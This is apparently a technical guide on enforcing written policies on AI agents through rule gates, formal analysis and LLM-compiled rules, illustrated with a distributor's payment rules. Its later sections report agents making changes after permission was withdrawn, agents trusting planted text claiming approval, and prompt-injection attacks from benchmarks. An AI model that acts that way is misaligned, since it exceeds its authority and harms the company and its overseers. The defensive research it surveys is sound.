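Cedar denies a request if any prohibition applies or if no permission applies, as in AWS's refund example. Cutler and colleagues proved that Cedar's design follows these rules using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They found several bugs in the process.

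Other systems let the developer choose the order of precedence. XACML, an older standard for access rules, offers several options, and they can give different verdicts. Take a €3,000 invoice without a delivery receipt, which R1 permits and R4 forbids:

| Precedence | Verdict on the €3,000 invoice |
|---|---|
| A prohibition overrides a permission | Refuse |
| A permission overrides a prohibition | Allow |
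| The first rule that applies decides | Allow if R1 comes first in the file, refuse if R4 does |

The last option is risky because someone who tidies up the file can change the policy by accident.

The distributor can add the third verdict, sending a payment for approval, by evaluating two sets of rules. The first contains R4, R6 and other rules that a manager's approval can't override, and the gate refuses any payment that fails any of them. The second contains R1, and the gate sends a payment for approval if it fails only this set. The gate immediately refuses a €12,000 invoice with no receipt, so no manager spends time on a payment that can't go ahead.

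When no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the company chooses. Refusing by default causes more false refusals, but people usually notice them. If the agent tries to merge two supplier records and no rule covers merging, a refusal prompts someone to write a rule. If the default is to allow, the merge goes through and nobody learns that a rule is missing. The distributor could reasonably allow lookups by default and refuse anything that changes a record or moves money.

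Even a default refusal can fail when one request contains several actions. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) tested a university's rules that let students receive grades but didn't mention students assigning them. XACML allows a request to name more than one action, so a student could ask to both receive and assign a grade, and the permission to receive covered both. A tool that updates a supplier's address and bank account in one call creates the same danger. The developer should split that tool into two operations.

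### When a fact is missing

R6 is written in the register as a requirement for a completed search because a prohibition would allow a payment whenever the search had not run. The way a missing fact leads to this result depends on the rule language.

Datalog uses negation as failure, so it treats any fact it can't derive as false. A prohibition on paying a sanctioned supplier `s` would be `Deny(a) :- Pay(a, s), Sanctioned(s)`. If the sanctions search never ran, there is no `Sanctioned` fact, so the rule doesn't deny the payment. A requirement that the supplier be cleared would be `Deny(a) :- Pay(a, s), not Cleared(s)`, which denies the payment if there is no `Cleared` fact.

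In Cedar, reading a missing attribute causes an error, and Cedar skips any policy that produces one. If the skipped policy would have permitted a payment, Cedar safely denies the payment unless another policy permits it. If the skipped policy would have forbidden the payment, the payment may go through.

Wording the rule as a requirement doesn't always help. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a policy that forbids connections to an administrators' system unless the attribute `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application should have set the attribute to false for connections from other networks, but it left the attribute out. The prohibition produced an error, so Cedar skipped it, and a general permission let the connections through. The solution is to check that the attribute exists before reading it, as R4b does with `resource has receipt`.

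According to its documentation, Cedar skips faulty policies because, if an error led to a denial, adding one bad policy to a hundred good ones could suddenly block every request. That concern is sensible for a photo-sharing website, but a payment made without a sanctions check may do more harm than an hour of blocked payments. Cedar reports any errors along with its decision, so the distributor's gate can refuse a payment whenever the report lists one.

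Developers can also catch these mistakes in advance by giving Cedar a schema that lists each kind of record and marks which attributes are optional. Cedar's validator then rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without checking that it exists.

The validator also finds spelling mistakes that ordinary tests can miss. One Cloud Please describes a policy that allows logins from the main site or by an emergency account, but misspells the attribute that identifies the account. Cedar reads that attribute only when the login comes from elsewhere, so the policy works until someone tries to use the emergency account away from the main site.

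A gate that uses a solver should check whether R1 can be violated, and refuse the payment if it can. If the gate instead checks whether R1 can be satisfied, and `managerApproved` has no value, the solver can set it to true without any evidence that a manager approved.

### What a program can prove before the rules run

Tests cover only the requests that someone thought to try. An analyzer translates the rules into a formula in which the request is an unknown, then uses a solver to search for a request that violates a given property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible request. If the solver finds one, the developer gets it as an example.

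Cedar's designers restricted the language so that this method would work reliably. Its translation is sound, meaning that any property the analyzer proves does hold, and complete, meaning that every violation it reports can occur. Torlak proved both properties for five analyses. Two check whether a set of policies denies every request or allows every request. The other three check whether two sets are equivalent, whether they never allow the same request, and whether one allows every request the other does.

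The tool in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* uses such checks to find several kinds of mistake, each of which could occur in the distributor's rules:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that can never apply | R1's second band starts above 500,000 cents, but the developer enters its upper limit as 50,000, in euros |
| A redundant permission | An old rule permits stationery payments up to €1,000, which R1 already covers |
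| A permission that a prohibition cancels | A waiver of R4 for a freight firm appears as a "permit" policy, so R4 still blocks the firm's invoices |
| A denial of every request of one kind | No rule lets anyone correct a supplier's address |

Cancelling the waiver is an easy mistake to make, because a Cedar permission never overrides a prohibition. In a similar example from AWS, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing service into three, including a separate ban on viewing private files. The analyzer finds that the new set, which looks equivalent to the original, stops owners from seeing their own private photos. The developer fixes this by moving the privacy condition into the permission for other users. The distributor should likewise put the waiver inside R4's "unless" condition.

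Torlak ran a similar tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published, and it found two possible mistakes in each of three of them. No application took more than seven seconds to analyze. AWS now applies automated reasoning to agents' rules too. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service takes rules that users write in plain English and, before the gate enforces them, checks for conditions that can never be met and permissions that are too broad or too narrow.

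More expressive languages offer weaker guarantees. Palumbo and colleagues can search FORGE's rules for redundancy and for contradictions, such as an action that one rule allows and another denies. But these searches may miss problems when rules refer to themselves, as the rule for outside information does. Sapien lets a condition be any Python function. Tiffany and colleagues note that earlier languages of this type allowed only equality tests so that programs could analyze the rules in advance.

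### Raising R1's limit to €7,500

Change-impact analysis finds every request whose verdict differs between two versions of the rules. Fisler and colleagues introduced it in 2005 with a tool called Margrave. Margrave represents each version as a diagram that tests one attribute at a time and ends in a verdict, then combines the two diagrams to show where the verdicts differ.

The method doesn't require anyone to write formal properties first. In the university example, a careless update gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight changes that granted new access, four of which involved external grades. An administrator could see that something was wrong because adding teaching assistants should not have affected those grades.

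Margrave didn't handle complex conditions, so it couldn't have compared amounts of money. Cedar's analyzer can. Suppose the finance director raises R1's first limit from €5,000 to €7,500:

| Invoice | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000.00 | Allow | Allow |
| €5,000.01 | Send for approval | **Allow** |
| €7,500.00 | Send for approval | **Allow** |
| €7,500.01 | Send for approval | Send for approval |
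| €6,000 with a budget manager's approval | Allow | Allow |
| €6,000 without a delivery receipt | Refuse | Refuse |

The verdict changes for exactly those payments that are above €5,000 and at most €7,500, have no manager's approval and satisfy every other rule.

AWS's tool classifies a new version as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each version allows something the other doesn't). It would report "more permissive" for this change, but also if the developer had typed €75,000 by mistake. To confirm the exact change, the developer can temporarily add a permission for payments above €5,000 and up to €7,500 to the old rules, then check whether the result is equivalent to the new rules. If the new limit is €75,000, the check fails and the solver returns a counterexample, such as an unapproved €8,000 invoice.

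The comparison should cover every operation, not just payments. The distributor's proxy for R7 allows some changes to bank details only if the company owes the supplier less than €5,000. If the developer stored that figure and R1's limit as one shared number, raising the limit would also relax the rule on bank details. The analyzer would report different outcomes for bank-detail requests, which the finance director never meant to affect.

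### What a proof leaves open

Torlak's analyses assume that every record a policy or request refers to exists, because almost any useful property fails if records can be missing. A proof about R6 therefore doesn't cover a payment whose supplier record failed to load. The analyses also depend on the solver being correct. The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but companies run a separate version written in Rust. The developers compare the two by running both on many random inputs, which can find differences but can't rule them out.

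The analyses also cover only one request at a time. Under the new limit, someone could split a €12,000 purchase into two invoices of €6,000 and avoid approval for both. The comparison would correctly list a €6,000 payment as newly allowed, but it wouldn't show that two of them could defeat R2.

Above all, the analyzer compares rules with other rules or with properties written by a developer, and it can't determine whether any of them matches the clause's meaning. It can still help people notice a mistake. Suppose the developer encoded R1's "up to" as "less than" in both versions. The list of changes would run from €5,000.00 to €7,499.99, and the finance director might notice that €5,000.00 should never have needed approval.

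Some mistakes leave no such clue. If `total` excludes tax but the finance director meant the limit to apply to the price with tax, both versions use the wrong amount and every proof still succeeds. An order of €7,000 plus 21% tax comes to €8,470, which is over the limit, but the gate would allow it without asking a manager.

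## Translating policies with language models and checking the result

A language model can draft the rules that a developer would otherwise write by hand. It reads the policy and a description of the agent's tools, then writes rules in Cedar, Datalog or another language the gate can evaluate. This saves time, but the model may leave out a clause, misread a condition or write a rule that can't work. The gate will apply the rules exactly as written, so someone has to find any faults before the rules take effect.

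Yu and colleagues measured how often such faults occur by running the compiler from their NOMOS system on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The compiler, which is separate from the system's gate, translates a written policy into rules.

### Four passes from text to rules

In the first pass, ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each one came from.

In the second pass, a language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when ..." with a condition from a fixed list and name the tools the rule covers. Code then works out whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. When an earlier version let the model write rules in its own way, some came out reversed and blocked the permitted case. Yu and colleagues report that the fixed list eliminated this error. The compiler runs this pass five times because the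 model can give different answers to the same question.

The third pass checks every candidate and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. From the remaining candidates, the compiler keeps a combination of rule type, condition and tool only if it appeared in most of the five runs.

The fourth pass writes out the final rules and a report of every repair and rejection. Each rule includes the policy sentence it came from, so when the gate blocks a call, it can show the agent the sentence behind the refusal.

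Only the second pass uses a model, gemma-4-26B, which is fairly small and can run on a company's own machines. People still have to prepare the list of conditions. Yu and colleagues wrote 34 for three kinds of customer service. Each condition needs a small program that evaluates it and two table entries. One entry lists the tools that can be called to clear the condition and lift the block. The other lists the arguments the condition reads. For R4, the distributor might define the condition "no matching delivery receipt", which reads the invoice number and can be cleared by calling `get_receipt`.

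### How the compiler checks a candidate

The third pass doesn't consult the policy text again. It uses only the candidate, the descriptions of the tools and the prepared tables, and it works through these steps:

1. Reject the candidate if its condition isn't on the fixed list.
2. Look up whether the condition makes a prohibition or a precondition.
3. Reject the candidate if only certain tools can clear its condition and the agent has none of them.
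4. Drop any tool that the agent doesn't have. Keep a rule for "all tools" only if its condition applies to every tool.
5. If the rule requires the user's confirmation, drop tools that only read information.
6. Drop any tool that lacks the argument the condition reads.
7. Drop any tool that can clear the condition.
8. Reject the candidate if no tools remain. Otherwise, send it to the vote.

Suppose the model translates R4 as "block `pay`, `get_receipt` and `update_address` while there is no matching delivery receipt". Step 6 drops `update_address` because it takes a supplier number but no invoice number. Step 7 drops `get_receipt` because the agent needs it to find the receipt. The remaining rule covers only `pay`, as intended.

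Another check compares candidates with one another and flags any that require contradictory states for the same tool, such as an order that is both pending and delivered.

### What went wrong, and how often

The compiler found structural defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%). A structural defect stops a rule from working properly, whatever the policy meant.

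| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Defect: blocks a tool that could clear the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Defect: requires confirmation just to read information | 5 | 0 |
| Defect: reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Defect: needs a tool that the agent doesn't have | 5 | 0 |
| Defect: covers "all tools" without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Dropped in the vote | 3 | 1 |
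| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

(The rows don't add up to the totals, because candidates that the compiler repaired went on to the vote.)

Most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules is harmless, since five runs naturally produce the same rule several times. In the faulty candidates, the model used real tools and conditions but combined them in ways that couldn't work.

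The worst example came from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their email address, or their name and postal code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past this point. Step 7 removed the two lookup tools from the rule, leaving a working rule that covers ten other tools.

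Voting does not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. Yu and colleagues tested this on a second set of candidates by switching off one check at a time. Without step 7, the authentication rule won its vote and entered the final set. With every check and the vote switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues gave the airline policy to a frontier model, which proposed 91 candidate rules at a cost of about a dollar. The compiler rejected six because they read an argument that the tool lacked. One faulty rule still reached the finished file. It required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, which would have blocked every call because the airline agent has no authentication tool. The gate dropped this rule when it loaded the file, a step at which it repeats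 most of the checks.

These counts come from two benchmark policies, and the gap between 37% and 13% suggests the rate depends heavily on the policy's text. The distributor can't assume either figure applies to its own policy. Yu and colleagues have published every rule they enforced, but their company keeps the compiler private, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't rerun the compiler that produced them.

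### Faults that pass the checks

Two rules can each pass step 7 and still block each other. Suppose one rule forbids looking up a delivery receipt until the agent has looked up the purchase order, and another forbids looking up the purchase order until the agent has looked up the receipt. Neither rule blocks the lookup that would satisfy it, so both pass, but the agent can never make either lookup. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules like this, and the gate loaded them without reporting a problem.

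A developer could catch such pairs with a simple search. The search first marks every tool that no rule blocks as usable. It then marks any tool whose blocks the usable tools can clear, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In this example, it never marks either lookup or `pay`, which depends on both.

A rule can also fail silently. Yu and colleagues wrote policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. In that version of the gate, a prohibition had no effect if the call lacked the argument that the prohibition checked. The compiler attached a condition on `recipient` to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. In a simulated Slack workspace, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through tools with mismatched rules. An added check replaced the mismatched conditions with broader ones, which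 stopped all 15 attacks but also blocked legitimate work. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57% to 14%. The distributor could make the same mistake by attaching R6's sanctions condition, which checks `supplier`, to a batch-payment tool that takes `suppliers`.

Other rules run without errors but have the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, and Yu and colleagues caught the error only by replaying old conversations.

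Finally, the compiler can miss a clause. It proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Yu and colleagues compared its rules with handwritten ones on calls from agents that had run without a gate. The compiled airline rules refused 228 of the 234 calls that the handwritten rules refused (97%), but the compiled retail rules refused only 153 of 190 (81%). Among other gaps, the compiled retail rules didn't restrict where a refund may go. The handwritten rules allowed none of the 228 calls that the compiled airline rules refused, and only six of the 159 that the compiled retail rules refused. Judged by the handwritten rules, omissions were therefore more common than unjustified refusals. Yu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in AgentSpec, an earlier rule language, in which rules that a model wrote for robots had a precision of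 96% (the share of flagged cases that were real violations) and a recall of 71% (the share of violations they caught).

Rejecting a faulty rule can create an omission too, because nothing then enforces the clause. In the in-car assistant that Bouchekir and colleagues built, a rule becomes advisory if the compiler can't match its required action to a real tool and valid arguments. A second model then decides case by case whether to raise it. That may be acceptable for car windows, but for R6, the distributor should not switch the agent on until someone has repaired the rule.

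### Comparing the rules with the text

The structural checks show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy clause it translates. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation of a policy into FORGE's Datalog rules has no formal guarantee, because a model may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text or misrepresent a condition. They therefore check that every requirement has a rule (coverage) and that every rule is based on a requirement (faithfulness).

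Suppose a policy sentence forbids sending a message to outsiders if it contains sensitive data and untrusted input has influenced it. The corresponding Datalog rule has three conditions: the action sends something outside, untrusted input influenced it, and it contains sensitive data. A reviewer can match each condition to part of the sentence. Without the sensitive-data condition, the rule would still cover the sentence but would not be faithful to it, because it would also forbid messages that contain no sensitive data.

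A translated rule can look faithful and still be weaker than the policy clause it comes from. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it. FORGE's version blocks a booking unless the condition `UserConfirmed` is true, but a yes anywhere earlier in the conversation makes that condition true, even if the customer was agreeing to a different reservation. The reviewer therefore has to read the definition of the condition as well as the rule that uses it.

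Yu and colleagues point out that the FORGE work does not report how often its translation produced each kind of defect. Its results for completed tasks and blocked attacks come from the finished rules, so they don't measure how much correction the model's first draft needed.

### Testing the rules against examples

Tests can reveal errors that are hard to see in the code. ToolGuard, a system by Zwerdling and colleagues, translates a policy into a guard program for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, a model also writes examples of compliance and violation, and ToolGuard turns these into tests and rewrites each guard until it passes them. The guards are then scored on 61 separate handwritten tests. These are stronger evidence than the generated tests because the model that wrote the guards did not choose the examples.

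Prose2Policy, the pipeline that turns access-control sentences into Rego, lacks this second set. Of the 389 statements it accepted, 371 produced code that compiled. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy then tested each rule with one request it should allow and one it should refuse. The rules passed 82.2% of the "allow" tests and 98.9% of the "refuse" tests.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because every rule refuses by default, so a rule that never allowed anything would pass its refusal test. The first figure is more informative, but Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to badly generated tests rather than bad rules. When simple code wrote the tests instead of a model, the rate fell to 62.1% for the same rules. Of the original 485 statements, 305 (63%) became rules that passed their allow tests.

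A rule can also pass its tests and still be wrong, because Prose2Policy generates both the rule and the tests from the same extracted parts of the sentence. If the model reads R1's "up to €5,000" as "less than €5,000", the rule will refuse a payment of exactly €5,000, and any test of that amount will expect a refusal. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognize this risk and suggest having a different model or a person write the tests.

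### Proving the rules against a contract

A translation can also come with a proof. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write both a policy function in Python and a contract for it. A contract in this sense is a formal statement of what the code must do, which programmers write as:

> {precondition} program {postcondition}

If the precondition is true when the program starts, the postcondition must be true when it finishes. For R1, the precondition might be that the total is not negative. The postcondition might be that if the program returns "allow" and the total is above €5,000, a budget manager has approved.

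VeriGuard first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation. It then generates tests and revises the code until the code passes. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract, and returns a counterexample or an error report if it doesn't.

The proof shows that the code satisfies the contract, but a model wrote the contract from the same request as the code, so both can contain the same misreading. After a failed proof, VeriGuard may revise either the code or the contract, so it could make the proof pass by weakening the contract instead of fixing a real error in the code. The first stage may be the most valuable to the distributor, because the finance director can say what "up to" means.

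Miculicich and colleagues evaluate the finished guards by how many attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent completes and how often the guards correctly allow or deny an action. These scores depend partly on the quality of the translation, but also on another model that fills in the function's arguments while the agent runs, so they don't isolate translation errors.

*interwhen* (2026) uses the same approach with Lean. A model writes a specification from the policy, then a checking program and a proof that the program is consistent with the specification. One such program checks where a refund will go before the agent cancels an order. Again, there is no proof that the specification matches the policy.

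### Critics, analyzers and second translations

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) combines two kinds of review in a loop. One model writes Cedar rules. Cedar's tools then check the syntax, look for rules that conflict or can never apply, and send any errors back for up to three more attempts. A second model compares the rules with the original text and scores them. Only this second review checks whether the rules preserve the policy's meaning, and it cannot guarantee that they do.

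Mondl and colleagues tested the result on a medical-records policy with 88 rules by replaying recorded runs of an agent. Depending on the test condition, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as evidence of broad coverage. The block rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a single rule that refused every change would have scored 100%. Many of the runs counted were ordinary tasks with no attack, and the study didn't measure how much legitimate work the rules would prevent. Some of the rules also came from an existing program's code rather than the policy, so the block rate doesn't measure translation alone.

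AWS applies automated reasoning to its translations of plain-English rules, but this can't confirm that a translation has the intended meaning. If the finance director wanted a €5,000 limit, a translation with a €50,000 limit would be just as logically sound.

Comparing two formal descriptions can expose errors that checking each one alone would miss. *MANTRA* (2026) compares a model of how a set of tools works with a list of checks on the agent's calls, such as a requirement to check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker. A solver searches for a sequence of calls, up to a set length, on which the two descriptions conflict. If it finds one, a developer can see exactly where they disagree. Similarly, the distributor could have two different language models translate R4, then use Cedar's analyzer to find an invoice that one version allows and the other refuses. The head of purchasing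 could then decide which version is right.

Yu and colleagues describe a method from Winston and colleagues in which a person guides a language model as it turns a policy into constraints for a solver. The solver then checks each of the agent's calls against those constraints. It can establish that a call satisfies them, but the person must judge whether the constraints match the policy.

### Why no check can certify the translation

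A proof relates one formal statement to another, so a program has to translate an English policy into a formal statement before it can compare it with anything, and that translation may be wrong. Tests, contracts and specifications are useful because a person can read a two-line contract more easily than 200 lines of code, but someone still has to check that they match the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises doubts about matching policies to intentions, but argues that developers should pair policy generation with formal verification.

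Policy text sometimes has more than one possible reading. The airline policy, for example, doesn't specify whether one yes covers several changes. FORGE accepts any earlier yes, while NOMOS requires a new one for every attempt, and the policy's wording permits both. In one test, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. NOMOS blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation.

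Yu and colleagues saw how much such readings matter when they audited the handwritten rules they used to measure compliance. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations behind 160 calls, along with the relevant clauses, and asked whether each call complied. The model and the handwritten rules disagreed on 77 of the 159 calls that received a verdict. This isn't a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many violations. In 30 of the disagreements, the model was wrong about a fact in the records, such as whether a flight had already left. In three, the handwritten rules had missed a violation. Another 43 were about interpretation, mostly whether one yes covered several changes, and one remained unresolved.

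Two translations can also agree and both be wrong. Under the airline policy, basic-economy customers may change cabin but not flights, and both changes go through the same tool. The compiled rule blocked that tool for every basic-economy booking, including for cabin upgrades that the policy permits. The handwritten rule did the same, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have exposed the error. Yu and colleagues found it only when they examined individual refusals.

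### What people should review

Programs are better than people at finding misspelled arguments, missing tools and rules that can never apply. Reviewers should leave those errors to automated checks and focus on whether the translated rules preserve the policy's meaning.

The reviewer should first read the rejected candidates and the sentences that produced no rule, because an omitted clause causes no error message. The distributor's register already has a row for each rule, so the reviewer can look for rows without a working translation. R5 should be among them if the compiler writes rules only for the gate.

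The next step is to check the programs that evaluate the conditions, because a condition's name can suggest a stricter test than the program performs. One of the AgentDojo policies allowed the agent to create only calendar events that the user had asked for. The compiled rule used the condition `action_requested_by_user`, which was true if the user had asked for almost any change. When a user asked the agent to send an email and an attacker's text contained an instruction to add a hotel booking to the calendar, the gate allowed the booking. For R6, the compliance officer should ask what makes `sanctions_search_completed` true, because the rule offers no protection if a search that timed out counts as completed.

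The reviewer should also compare each rule with the full list of tools. The retail compiler correctly produced a rule requiring confirmation before changes, but it didn't apply the rule to the tool that changes a customer's address. R7 would have the same weakness if its rule covered `change_bank_details` but not the tool that merges supplier records.

The rule's owner should write some of the worked examples personally, without looking at the generated code or tests. For R1, the finance director might add an example in which a credit note reduces an invoice to €4,900. If the director can't say what should happen in that case, the policy needs another sentence before the model translates it again.

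## Supplying facts the check can rely on

A correct rule gives a wrong verdict if the gate applies it to wrong facts, and studying the rule won't reveal the mistake. In the earlier example of 40 barcode scanners at €300 each, only 38 arrived, and R4 stopped the payment. If a warehouse clerk had copied "40" from the delivery note without counting, the same rule would have allowed the payment, and the distributor would have paid €600 for two scanners it never received.

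### Where the facts for R1 to R7 come from

| Source | Facts it supplies | Rules | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, with orders and receipts | Totals, quantities, prices, earlier purchases | R1, R2, R4, R5 | That the goods really arrived |
| Supplier register | Supplier's identity, bank details, change history | R2, R3, R6, R7 | That two records belong to different firms |
| Identity system | Who is logged in and what role they hold | R1, R3 | That an approver read the invoice |
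| Sanctions lists | Listed names | R6 | Who controls an unlisted firm |
| Clock | Today's date | R5 | When the invoice arrived |
| Statements by people | Approvals, complaints about goods, notes of phone calls | R1, R5, R7 | That the statement is true |

The last column matters because a source that is reliable for one fact may be worthless for another. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes listing the properties each source can establish and rejecting its evidence for any others. For example, a software test can't establish that a person with authority approved something. An approval record, in turn, may not establish that the person considered the request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably routine, but the company suspects that approving has become a habit.

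Facts that come from people's statements need particular care. Some of the airline rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling. The customer's statement is enough if the policy depends only on what the customer said, but if the reason also has to be true, the gate needs a second source to confirm it.

### Why the agent's own claims don't count

Suppose the €12,000 invoice includes the line "Approved by your budget manager on March 3", but no manager has seen the invoice. The agent treats the line as true and adds `approved=true` to its call. If the gate accepts that argument, R1 is satisfied and the payment goes through. If the gate ignores the argument and checks the approval system, it finds no record and sends the call for approval, so a manager sees the invoice before it is paid.

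AuthorityFlow, a research system described in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026), accepts a fact only if the evidence implies it and the source has authority to state it. The line on the invoice implies that a manager approved, but a supplier has no authority to say so. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that a source may help an agent act on a permission without being able to extend that permission. If a user allows an agent to send a report to Alice, the company directory can supply her address, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't authorize the agent to do so.

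Yu and colleagues tested their gate against planted text containing false statements about the facts it checked. In 144 simulated banking runs, the text stated that the account holder had approved the change and that the recipient was already known. The agent issued the attacker's call in 61 runs, and the gate blocked it every time. The gate was so strict that it also blocked a legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in the bill the user had asked the agent to pay. The distributor can avoid this by taking account numbers from its supplier register.

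An agent can also create a false fact by writing to a record that the gate relies on. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of the confirmation. Zhao accepts only the server's record as proof, and it must include the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment so that nobody can reuse the approval for something else. Similarly, a payment approval should specify the invoice, the amount and the bank account. The agent should not have write access to approvals or delivery receipts, since an agent that can enter receipts can satisfy R4 by itself.

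Outsiders may be able to write to trusted records as well. Yu and colleagues warn, but did not test, that an attacker could send a company a small payment and so appear in its history as a known party. Counting only parties that the company itself has paid would block this attack.

### Stale, duplicate, converted and missing data

Suppose the distributor copies the sanctions lists at 2:00 each night. A government adds a supplier at 10:00, and the gate allows a payment to it at 15:00 because the gate's copy predates the change. To prevent this, the gate can store the time it obtained each fact and apply a maximum age. An hour might suit sanctions lists, while a purchase order can be months old as long as nobody has amended it. When the copy of the sanctions lists is too old, the gate should treat R6's search as incomplete.

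Duplicate supplier records make totals too low. If one firm appears as both "Nordlager GmbH" and "Nord-Lager", two related orders of €30,000 each look like purchases from different firms, so R2's check does not add them up to €60,000. A shared tax number or bank account is the usual sign of a duplicate. Giving each firm one permanent identifier and using it in every rule fixes this. Comparing names can also block legitimate work, as Tiffany and colleagues found when generated rules required "London Luxury Hotel" but the database had "London Luxury".

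Exchange rates can change which approval an invoice needs when the amount is near a limit. An invoice for $5,400 comes to €4,954 at $1.09 to the euro and €5,047 at $1.07, so it may need no approval on Monday and a manager's approval on Tuesday. An agent that retries refused calls could get a payment through by waiting for a better rate. The finance director should fix the source and date of the rate, such as a central bank's rate on the invoice date, and the gate should store the rate with its verdict. Every amount also needs a currency code. If the gate reads £4,800 as €4,800, it applies the lowest band of R1, although the invoice is worth €5,520 at €1.15 to the pound.

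A missing field may look like a negative answer. If a search of the dispute log returns nothing, it could mean that nobody has disputed the invoice or that the log failed to load. Zhao's example includes an email whose permission record may have disappeared when a server lost an hour of logs. Zhao calls the case undecidable because the permission may have existed even though no record shows it. Each source should therefore be able to return "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", and the gate should report which record is missing. The developer's rule determines whether the gate then blocks the action.

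### Facts that change between the check and the payment

A fact can change between the gate's check and the payment. Suppose the gate allows the €12,000 payment at 10:00 because a manager has approved it. The manager withdraws the approval at 10:01, but the payment system still sends the money at 10:02. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on three customer-service tasks, withdrawing permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all three tasks. The benchmark scored all 12 of these runs as successes because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

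Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes. In a larger test, each model had 36 runs in which an approval or another condition changed partway through, and the prompt forbade acting after that. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 25 runs without a notice of the change, but in only one with a notice. Gemma 4 31B acted in 34 runs without a notice and 10 with one. A status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol consulted it after the condition changed in 34 runs and made two unauthorized changes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consulted it in 12 and made 22.

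The remedy is to repeat the check in the same indivisible step as the write, for instance under a database lock, so that nothing can change in between. This is difficult when approvals and payments are in separate systems. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a short-lived reservation for one exact payment, and the payment system uses it up as it pays. The reservation can remain valid until it expires even if the manager withdraws the approval, so a 60-second reservation can delay the effect of the withdrawal by up to about a minute.

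The repeated check must also confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves the invoice, and someone then changes the supplier's bank account. A second manager approves payment to the new account but then withdraws that approval. If the gate checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval is for the current account, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers this payment.

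Weaker measures leave much of the problem in place. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that merge a check with the action that follows it, which together lowered the rate of such vulnerabilities in agents' runs from 12% to 8%.

A timeout creates a related uncertainty, because the payment may have gone through without a confirmation arriving. Zhou and Zhang recommend using the same identifier for every attempt so the service can recognize a repeat. They also note that an agent may change the arguments or switch tools when it retries. The distributor should therefore derive the identifier from the supplier and invoice number, and treat the invoice as possibly paid until the bank reports the outcome.

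### Predicates that need a reader

Under R5, the distributor has to know whether anyone has disputed an invoice, but staff don't always log disputes. A warehouse worker might write to a colleague, "Half of these scanners won't switch on." No database field records this complaint, but a language model can read the message and classify it as a dispute or not. The gate still applies the rule exactly, but one of its inputs now has an error rate.

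Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time, both when there is a complaint and when there isn't. Every invoice satisfies all the other rules, so the gate holds an invoice for review only if the model finds a complaint. The table gives the results for 10,000 invoices.

| | Complaints about 1% of invoices | Complaints about 20% of invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices with a complaint | 100 | 2,000 |
| Complaints missed, so the gate allows payment | 2 | 40 |
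| Invoices held without a complaint | 198 | 160 |
| Wrong verdicts | 200 | 200 |
| Share of holds that are wrong | 198 of 296 (67%) | 160 of 2,120 (8%) |

The total is the same because both error rates are 2%. But when complaints are rare, two out of three holds are mistakes, and staff may stop taking holds seriously. When complaints are common, most holds are justified, but the gate lets through 20 times as many invoices it should have held.

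Code can reduce errors by limiting how many cases the model has to judge. If 9,000 of the 10,000 invoices have no messages about them, code can mark those as having no complaint. The model then reads messages about only 1,000 invoices and, at a 2% error rate, makes about 20 mistakes instead of 200.
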